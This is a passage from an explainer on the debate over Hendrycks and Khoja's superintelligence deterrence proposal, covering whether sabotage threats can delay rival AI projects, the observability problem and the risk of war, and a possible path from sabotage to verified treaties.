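Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without a precise line. The United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this by taking down its power grid. They also expect self-improving AI to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Even if a threat failed to stop a project, it could force a state to spend money protecting it. These replies make delay plausible, but they give less reason to think sabotage could stop a determined state indefinitely.

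Poor information could make sabotage dangerous as well as ineffective. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find each other's progress harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit. In an example from *Against racing to AGI*, a state wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data center and considers firing missiles at it, risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates this danger anyway, and that MAIM's rules would reduce it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high under a system of sabotage and low under an internationally agreed halt, the outcome MIRI favors.

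Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will hold for some years, though they don't expect it to last forever. They also hope it will give states a reason to accept verified agreements, because each state would rather inspect its rival than guess what the rival is doing. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, sabotage could be the first stage of a policy and treaties the second, and governments would need to know where the large clusters are during both stages.
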